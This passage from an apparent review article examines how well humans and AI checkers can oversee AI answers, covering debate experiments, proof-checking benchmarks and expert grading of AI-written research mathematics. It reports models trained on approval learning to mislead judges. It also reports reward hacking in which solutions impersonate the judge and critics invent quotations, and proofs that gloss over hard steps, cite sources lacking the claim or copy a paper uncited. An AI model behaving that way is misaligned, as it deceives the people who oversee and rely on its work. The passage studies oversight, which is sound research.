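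In the basic debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear. They correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 at the end. If all 92 had guessed, they would have scored 57.6% or better about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its rise could be a recovery from an unluckily low start, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. The evidence is stronger if we include the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, whose accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Final accuracy was 61% across both sets of readers, and 75% among the roughly one quarter who were at least 85% confident.

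Model judges started with much higher accuracy because they already knew most of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% after them. Models following such an instruction may not behave like people who are mistaken, so this result is weak evidence about stubbornness.

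Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more than models. Their human results would then resemble the hidden-text experiments more than research, because the participants needed facts about mirror life or supersonic aircraft and did not have to follow a long argument. No expert had verified the statements.

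Using several judges helped people more than it helped models. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, the majority was right 63% of the time, up from 43% before reading it. Discussing the question afterwards did not raise accuracy further. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, and a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, which fits the earlier evidence that copies of a model tend to err together. But the judges on these mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not fully explain the improvement.

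### Training a model to win approval

Judging a model's answers is harder when the model has learned from the judge's own verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers used it to train one model to answer QuALITY questions and another to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The models got no better at the tasks but became more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on QuALITY and by 18 on programming.

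That result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in 2025 and blamed much of the effect on bugs that had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they reran one of the experiments with corrections, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute that optimizing for approval can teach a model to mislead people.

Experiments with model judges show the same danger. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school arithmetic, rewarding the answers that a fixed judge marked as right. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers to new questions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. The judge's false acceptance rate on the training problems rose from 27% to 86%. A 7-billion-parameter judge did better, but its false acceptance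 rate still nearly tripled, from 16% to 47%.

One of the answers that fooled the larger judge was a fluent solution with a plain arithmetic error. It correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. Training on the true answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so the judge isn't the only reason its accuracy failed to improve.

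Debate may slow this down. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, its verdicts got worse, and eventually the solutions got worse too.

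In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer than without the critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the steady accuracy than on the small gain in peak accuracy, because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop.

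Training did not make the critic honest. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The cap also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error.

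When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply helped a good deal here, although rebuttals had made almost no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training. In another variant, relevant to process supervision, the writer had to set out its solution in numbered steps, with no critic. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

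### Two answers, one of them right

Nearly all of these experiments gave the judge two answers and guaranteed that one was right. The judge could therefore treat a flaw in one answer as evidence for the other, even without understanding either argument. When the debate is about a research claim, both debaters may be wrong, or the question may rest on a mistaken assumption. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. came closer to research conditions by having the model write its own solution, which the judge could accept or reject, but they too used tasks whose answers a program could check.

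These experiments also use an even split of right and wrong answers, so their results don't show how judges would do when right answers are scarce. Michael and colleagues' judges were wrong 16% of the time on QuALITY. If a judge of research claims accepted 16% of wrong claims and rejected 16% of right ones, and 1% of all claims were right, only 5% of the claims it accepted would be right.

Known answers also let experimenters notice when a judge is failing and improve it. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a plan to train the judge extensively on questions with known answers. For research-level claims, experimenters would have to train the judge on claims that experts have since settled, and a judge that does well on those could still fail on open ones.

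## Tests of automatic error-finding, from quiz questions to research papers

In an error-finding test, a model reads a single answer or argument, and researchers compare its objections with mistakes that people have already confirmed. In most of the debate experiments, a judge instead chose between two answers. Researchers have run error-finding tests on work ranging from trivia answers to published papers, so the results give some indication of how error-finding changes as the work gets harder.

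### Facts and school arithmetic

Suppose a model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, when the right year is 1941. If a second model assigns "1942" a low probability, that is a warning sign. Gorbett and Jana measured this warning sign.

They tested this on small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and compared it with two other ways of using a second model. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

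| What the second model does | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rates how probable the answer is | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Answers the question itself, for comparison | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the second model for a verdict was hardly better than guessing, at least on factual questions. Having it answer the question itself worked best on all three sets, and much better on arithmetic than on trivia. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that can do the sums can catch a mistake by redoing them. More reasoning doesn't help with a trivia question if the model never learned the fact.

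The second model is useful on trivia only if it knows things the first one doesn't. When the second model was much more accurate than the first, its probabilities were a better guide to which trivia answers were wrong. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, the probabilities scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

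As with the birthday record, an encyclopaedia or a search tool could settle the date, but only if the checker can use it. In a version of the trivia test that came with passages to read, comparing answers scored 0.78, about the same as without the passages.

### Competition proofs

Solving the problem again helps less when checking a proof, because two correct proofs may have almost nothing in common, so the checker has to find a fault in the argument itself. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on *Hard2Verify*, a set of 200 olympiad-level solutions in which their graders had marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong.

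GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 56%. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and 86% of wrong ones. Most weak checkers failed in this way, by accepting nearly everything, so an overseer who relied on one would see few rejections even when many steps were wrong.

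In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point, then treated their coefficients as equal. That doesn't follow, since x² and x are both 1 when x is 1. The human graders caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model used as a checker, passed the step without comment. The checker also passed a proof by cases that left out one of the cases.

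The score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, rose from 60 to 71 when it reasoned for longer, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings made almost no difference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found Claude's mistakes easier to catch than those of GPT-5 and Gemini, the two stronger models.

Pandit and colleagues also had these three models check their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this shows only that the model checked better than it would have by accepting every step. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that accepts them all judges 60% correctly.

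*Hard2Verify* tests only whether models can tell if each step is right. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task of awarding partial credit. People planted errors in the official solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. The study measured the models' agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

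Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the official solution and marking scheme. The best model reached only 0.53 without either, the condition closest to research. Several models also gave marks that were too high. Gemini 3 Pro's were about 1.4 points too high on average, even with the official solution.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model write a defence of each possible mark and then judge repeatedly which defence was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs the official solution. The test is also small, and errors people plant in a polished solution may differ from those models make.

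### Breaking a research proof into parts

A research paper is much longer than an olympiad solution, and a mistake on page 20 may depend on a definition on page 3. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make such proofs easier to check by giving them some of the structure of a computer-checked proof while keeping ordinary mathematical language. The method has four steps:

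1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and says which other modules it uses. Modules can't depend on each other in a circle. The model can also compare its version with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it uses are correct.
3. The model reads all the error reports and decides which ones matter, according to how strict the user wants it to be. Someone about to publish may care about typos that a grader would ignore.
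4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this as though it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. The rewriting put the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the model detected the mismatch.

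On *Hard2Verify*, eight runs of pseudo-formalisation with GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps. The same model found about as many when it just read each solution eight times, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution.

To test pseudo-formalisation on research, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench, a set of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later posted a correction naming the faulty lemma or theorem. The papers contain 109 such errors. Pseudo-formalisation found more errors and raised fewer false alarms than plain reading, but with either approach the model still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.

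These figures could be too high or too low. A report counted as a hit if it named the right place in the paper, so the model could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason. The model also reported several errors per paper that matched no known error, and these all counted as false alarms, though some may have been real mistakes that the authors never noticed or never mentioned.

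A smaller set, FirstProofGradingBench, records what each error is as well as where it is. It contains 16 proofs with 24 errors from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI systems' answers to research problems. On this set, Barkallah and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, with web search. A single run found 66% of the referees' errors, compared with 54% for plain reading, and about three-quarters of the reports were correct with either method. With more runs, the 66% rose to 71%, but plain reading improved little.

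The set has only 24 errors, so the rise from 66% to 71% is about one more error found, and the lead over plain reading is about three. The set also includes only proofs on which the referees agreed, and proofs that divide experts may be harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues also dropped one AI system's proofs because each had so many errors.

### Proposing an error, then confirming it

A checker that reports every possible problem will catch more wrong proofs but also reject more right ones. To address this, Nie and colleagues use a proposer to search for possible errors and a separate validator to decide whether each one is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

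The proposer reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text available. It can suggest too many errors because the validator will discard most of the bad suggestions. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and the solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives. The checker rejects solutions that score above a threshold.

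The idea is that confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one. On the same scale that Gorbett and Jana used, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 on research-level solutions when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. But the validator can't confirm an error that hasn't been proposed. On *Hard2Verify*, Nie and colleagues found that failures to propose the error already accounted for nearly all the wrong solutions that passed.

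They also trained the validator on examples of serious and spurious errors. The next table shows how many wrong solutions each version rejected with its threshold set to reject at most 5% of right ones. The last row gives an estimate, from the reading-cost formula, of how many solutions an expert would have to read to find one right answer if one solution in a hundred is right.

| Checker (gpt-oss-120b) | Putnam problems | *Hard2Verify* | Research problems |
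|---|---|---|---|
| 16 plain readings | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposer and validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Proposer and trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| Expert readings per right answer, trained validator | 12 | 19 | 40 |

For the research problems, the false acceptance rate is 37.7%. Among 10,000 solutions, the checker would pass 95 of the 100 right ones and about 3,730 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The expert would have to read roughly 40 solutions for each right one, compared with 100 without a checker. At two and a half hours each, the average in *Hard2Verify*, reading 40 solutions would take 100 hours, and research proofs probably take longer to read.

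The Putnam result may overstate how well the validator finds errors. The right solutions were official and the wrong ones came from models, so the validator could have learned to recognize the style of an official solution. Its training data also included other Putnam problems. In *Hard2Verify*, where models wrote all the solutions, training brought no improvement. Comparing 19 with 40 readings is therefore a better guide to how competition and research problems differ than comparing 12 with 40.

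Nie and colleagues also set the thresholds using the test solutions, so a checker could reject more than 5% of right solutions on new problems. One or two unusual solutions can change the results a lot. When Nie and colleagues required the untrained version to keep every right Putnam solution, the share of wrong ones it rejected fell from 70% to zero.

They deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's ability. With leading models, the same method found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it reviewed, so these rejection rates probably understate what the best checkers can do. When the method also used pseudo-formalisation to propose errors, it rejected 94.4% of wrong solutions on *Hard2Verify*, which would cut the expert's reading to about seven solutions per right answer.

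### Three claimed solutions to an open problem

Checkers can also disagree about a proof when nobody knows the answer. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system to work on an open problem, which asks for the largest fraction of a conversation that an adversary can erase without the message being lost. Earlier work had placed this fraction between 3/5 and 2/3. A proof had to pass checks by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

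Twelve attempts reached the checkers. Gemini approved three, all claiming that the answer was exactly 2/3, and GPT-5.4 rejected those three. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported three solutions to the problem. No expert judged the disputed proofs, so it isn't certain that Gemini was wrong, and twelve attempts are too few to estimate an error rate.

The third checker had failed without anyone noticing. In ten of the twelve cases, Claude returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system recorded as a rejection whether or not the proof was correct.

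Of the 93 lemmas the system added to its library of proved results, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, a checker showed that a proof's reasoning gave 4/9, not the 5/8 stated in the proof. The system saved this calculation as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a refutation.

### Errors in other sciences

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made from 83 papers in ten scientific fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors had admitted, including faulty equations, duplicated images and numbers that didn't match between text and tables.

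In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors in one reading and 38% in four readings. Only 6% of its reports matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find each known error. These overall scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between types of error are still useful. In four readings, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which is weaker at mathematics, found 44% of them.

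Experts then examined the models' output on a few of the papers. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in the proofs of two main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only the one section that the gap didn't affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid. One was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration in the final mixture, but the paper never showed the calculation.

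Gemini also noticed that the chemistry paper gave a surface area in square centimetres instead of square metres, an error of a factor of 10,000. This was almost certainly a real typo, but the scoring counted Gemini's report as a false alarm because the typo wasn't among the admitted errors. Son and colleagues think such cases are rare because this was the only one in their case studies, but those studies covered only a handful of papers.

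Models do much better on short answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could both tell that a solution was flawed and identify the flaw. In medical answers, o3 identified the flaw 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. In solutions to graduate-level science questions, it identified the first error 69% of the time.

Noticing that a solution is wrong and identifying the error turned out to be different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. All the models had trouble with arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In one test, they read explanations that were right about whether a program worked but contained faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, compared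 with 26% for the human experts.

Some of these apparent failures may be problems with the labels. Even when o3 was given both the correct and the flawed science solutions, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. Disagreement about where the first error is might therefore explain more than half of its misses without the correct solution.

Medicine was worse in this respect. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but each agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers left out of the test the 97 of 319 questions on which neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. They also left out the 20% of sentences about surgery on which two reviewers disagreed. These exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy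 but remove the cases where an overseer would have the most trouble.

### The same checker on easier and harder work

The next table compares each checker's scores across tasks, because comparing a weak checker on research papers with a strong one on quiz questions would exaggerate the effect of the task. Scores are comparable only within a row, since what they measure varies between rows.

| Checker | Easier material | Harder material |
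|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, finding the first error | 78 (school to olympiad problems) | 37 (*Hard2Verify*) |
| GPT-5.4 mini with pseudo-formalisation, errors found in eight runs | about 90% (*Hard2Verify*) | about 60% (mathematics papers) |
| gpt-oss-120b with trained validator, wrong solutions rejected | 83% (*Hard2Verify*) | 62% (research problems) |
| o3, errors identified in one reading | 69% (science questions) | 21% (published papers) |

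Every checker did worse on the harder material, but the papers are also much longer. Those in SPOT average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images, with many more places for mistakes. Length probably explains part of the drop on mathematics papers, because pseudo-formalisation improved recall there but not on the shorter competition solutions. It may not explain all of the drop, since the model missed roughly 40% of the known errors even when checking one short module at a time, although the rewriting may have removed some of those errors.

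The tests also define errors differently. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so a checker that notices one mistake can often find several wrong steps. In the mathematics papers, each error is a single faulty lemma or theorem. The harder test for o3, SPOT, also included images. On the 48 SPOT errors that could be found from the text alone, o3 found 35%, so the gap with the science questions is smaller but still large.

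Trivia isn't clearly at the easy end of this scale. Checking a fact was harder than checking arithmetic for the small models that Gorbett and Jana tested, because the models couldn't work out the fact. Answers that can be derived from the question are easier to check, but they get harder as the derivations grow longer and require more specialist knowledge.

Except for the planted errors, every error in these tests is one that somebody eventually found. Errors that nobody has noticed can't be included, and they may well be harder to find. If so, checkers would find a smaller share of all the errors in research papers than of the known ones.

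## AI answers to research mathematics, graded by experts

Experts grade a new AI-written proof without a list of confirmed errors, reading until they find a fault or are satisfied that there isn't one. Their grades give the most direct estimates so far of p, the share of answers to research problems that are right.

### From 700 open problems to 13 answers

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in the Erdős Problems database, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Aletheia as a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language.

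Automatic checking left 212 candidate answers to the 700 problems, and mathematicians graded 200 of them. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those, about one in every 15 answers graded, answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

These counts also give a lower bound on the automatic checker's false acceptance rate. If the agent gave at most one answer per problem, at most 637 answers were wrong, and the checker passed at least 137 of them, which is more than a fifth. The checker's false rejection rate is unknown because the experts graded only answers that it had passed.

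Four out of five valid answers in this study, 50 in all, were correct but beside the point because they had misread the problem, often in a way that made it trivial. Suppose a database entry asks whether every whole number has some property, but Erdős meant every sufficiently large one. An agent can "disprove" the conjecture by noting that it fails for 2. As with the degenerate counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' study, rejecting this disproof takes someone who knows why Erdős asked the question.

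Of the 13, the current version of the paper counts five as seemingly new solutions that the agent found by itself and eight as already in the literature. An earlier version counted six as new, but the team then reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. Liu, writing in November, puts the number of new solutions at four. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature harder than checking whether a proof was correct, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting it. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

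Liu mentions Erdős problem 397, one of several for which AI systems produced proofs in January, some with a formal version in Lean. The problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, which a computer check of the proof wouldn't have revealed.

### Anonymous proofs of unpublished theorems

One way to rule out earlier solutions is to use questions with unpublished answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research, each of which they had answered with a proof of about five pages or less. In February they published the questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

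Anyone could take part, and there was no formal grading. According to Liu, experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten answers correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. But OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts for it to present, so its score doesn't measure how often the model would be right without help. The Harvard Mathematics Department reported that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

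The second batch was run much more strictly than the first. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. A referee checked each proof, and some needed revision. The contributors also gave the problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten that were eventually used. This screening makes the batch harder than a random sample of such problems.

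Four AI systems then had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and gave each of the 39 solutions to two or three specialists from a pool of 30. (A technical fault had prevented one harness from producing a solution to one problem.)

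Referees could grade a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. A proof with a real mistake could still get minor revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist would fix it correctly and that the fix wouldn't need review. A correct proof couldn't be graded below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations alone.

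### Meticulous where it was easy

Together, the four systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best single system passed six or seven. On a problem in stochastic analysis, one system impressed the referees with a correct approach that differed from the human one. None of the four made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

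The referees noticed that many of the proofs covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes justifying a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that didn't contain it.

This makes spot checks much less useful. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and the only two that matter are unjustified. Someone who checks five steps at random will miss both about three times in four, and will have confirmed only five careful, routine steps. A specialist does better by going straight to the steps that should be hard, but has to know which ones they are.

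One of the ten problems involves several coins with assigned weights that add up to 1. Each coin lands heads with the same probability q, and the task is to find the values of q for which the total weight of the heads is at least q with probability at least q. A harness from UCLA based its proof on a lemma presented as a consequence of published work. The lemma didn't seem to appear in the cited sources, and all three referees rejected the proof after a counterexample to the lemma was built.

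ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly in Zürich, received a passing grade on the same problem without fully answering it. It settled some ranges of p and proved the inequality for two families of values, one of them apparently new. But it missed a link to an old conjecture that the contributors had used to cover all very small values. The contributors didn't have a complete answer either, and they suspect finding one may be about as hard as settling the conjecture.

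In computability theory, a harness from Princeton tried to prove that no structure of a certain kind exists, although the contributors had already built one. Both referees rejected the attempt. A referee checking a proof about a conjecture that is still open would have no such example to show that the conclusion was false.

In a third case, three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line in places, down to the labels in its diagrams, without citing it. Referees who knew the paper spotted this at once, but someone who didn't know it might well have praised the argument as original.

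### A penalty for wrong proofs

In June, OpenAI supplied a prompt that told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof, which discouraged it from admitting defeat. In October, the organisers gave systems a reason to admit it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in the third batch ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and a blank scoring zero, so a submitted solution could score lower than a blank.

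If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely than not to be right. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with the confidence threshold set at 50%. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that this rule makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the score.

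First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, each with one attempt per question. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, left five of the ten problems blank, so the referees had only five of its proofs to read.

The results were much better than in June. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven. In the second batch, ProofCouncil had answered seven and OpenAI's model five. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The human proofs could also be longer this time, up to 12 pages.

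Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in all its submissions. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. An overseer who received ten proofs from ProofCouncil and ten from Humanize would have eleven wrong proofs, ten of them from Humanize.

Correct proofs could still be hard to use. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition. A correct but badly explained answer takes longer to confirm, so the correctness grades don't reflect all the work that remains.

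### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

The same model can do far worse on other problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open as of August 2026. Bloom had chosen them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, which made the task harder, but they could spend $300 per problem, about 80 times what GPT-6 Astra's run on First Proof cost per problem.

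In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that an internal model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

| Date in 2026 | System | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
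| January | Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 13 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 from First Proof | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 10 from First Proof | 7 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 new ones from First Proof | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 new ones from First Proof | 9 |
| October | Humanize (Kimi K3) | 10 new ones from First Proof | 0 |
| August or later | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 |
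| October | OpenAI internal model | About 4,000 open problems | About 234, by OpenAI's count |

The best systems are now right more often than not on well-posed problems with a short proof that somebody already knows. The premise that wrong answers outnumber right ones still holds for weaker systems, and it may well hold for the strongest ones on problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve. An overseer can't apply a value of p from one kind of problem to the other, even for the same model in the same month.

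The table counts problems solved, but p among the answers submitted can be much higher than the share of problems solved, because a system that gives up on a problem submits no wrong proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Lean rejects wrong proofs before anyone has to read them.

Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system that could solve 60% of problems like those in the third batch would get nine or more right about one time in twenty. The problems changed between June and October, so some of the improvement could be due to luck or an easier set. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches.

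Most announced results come with no such table. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator" because developers rarely say how many problems they tried.

### The cost of reading

In June, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. If they read throughout, grading each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had written its ten solutions for only $117 in total, and by October GPT-6 Astra's ten cost $36, or less than $4 each.

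OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, which by Liu's count cover the 372 results. At the June rate, one person would need about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years, to referee them all, and no single person would have the expertise. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

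In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a model to sort nearly 33,000 mathematics preprints by what their authors disclosed about AI. The share in which AI made a substantive contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. These papers included 717 records of work on named open problems, 510 of which described the problem as fully resolved. Those descriptions are the preprint authors' own, with no independent check of the mathematics.

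The mathematician Henry Cohn wrote in September 2026 about the technical debt of AI-generated mathematics. Technical debt is a programmers' term for a shortcut that saves work now but creates more work for somebody later. According to Nie and colleagues, Cohn warned that producing AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community. Liu similarly asks mathematicians not to produce piles of AI text in areas they don't understand.

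However, publishing early lets the right specialist find a mistake sooner. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of its October release. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Withholding every unread proof would also have delayed the many correct ones.

But Cohn's objection would hold even if most of the proofs were right, because somebody still has to read them before others can safely build on them. A higher p only reduces the time wasted on wrong proofs. His concern is who does the reading. A developer who pays referees, as First Proof does with modest research funding, is in a different position from one who posts hundreds of manuscripts and waits for others to check them.

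Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints they checked, which gives some idea of what careful reading might turn up. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and Nie and colleagues think human experts might have needed substantial effort to find them. The theorems may still be true, since authors can often repair a flawed argument.

Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own early record, in which 17 withdrawals and repairs affected less than 5% of the 372 results. If only 5% of the manuscripts contained the kind of mistakes Nie and colleagues were counting, it would be practically impossible for all eleven in a random sample to have them. Either these eleven were unusually likely to have problems, or smaller mistakes are far more common than the corrections suggest.

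Liu, who helped develop the method of Nie and colleagues, reports another case. Systems using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of review of a number theory paper on the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves. The method then found an error, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggested fixes.

If each round had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 7% of the time. The rounds probably tended to miss the same things, like the judges that Iyengar called repeatedly with little benefit. This is a single case from one of the method's developers, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat a dozen clean AI reviews as a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

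The same method can save experts' time. Nie and colleagues used it to check the output of a proof-writing system, and it helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a body of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Human experts have since confirmed the proofs.

### When the referees are wrong

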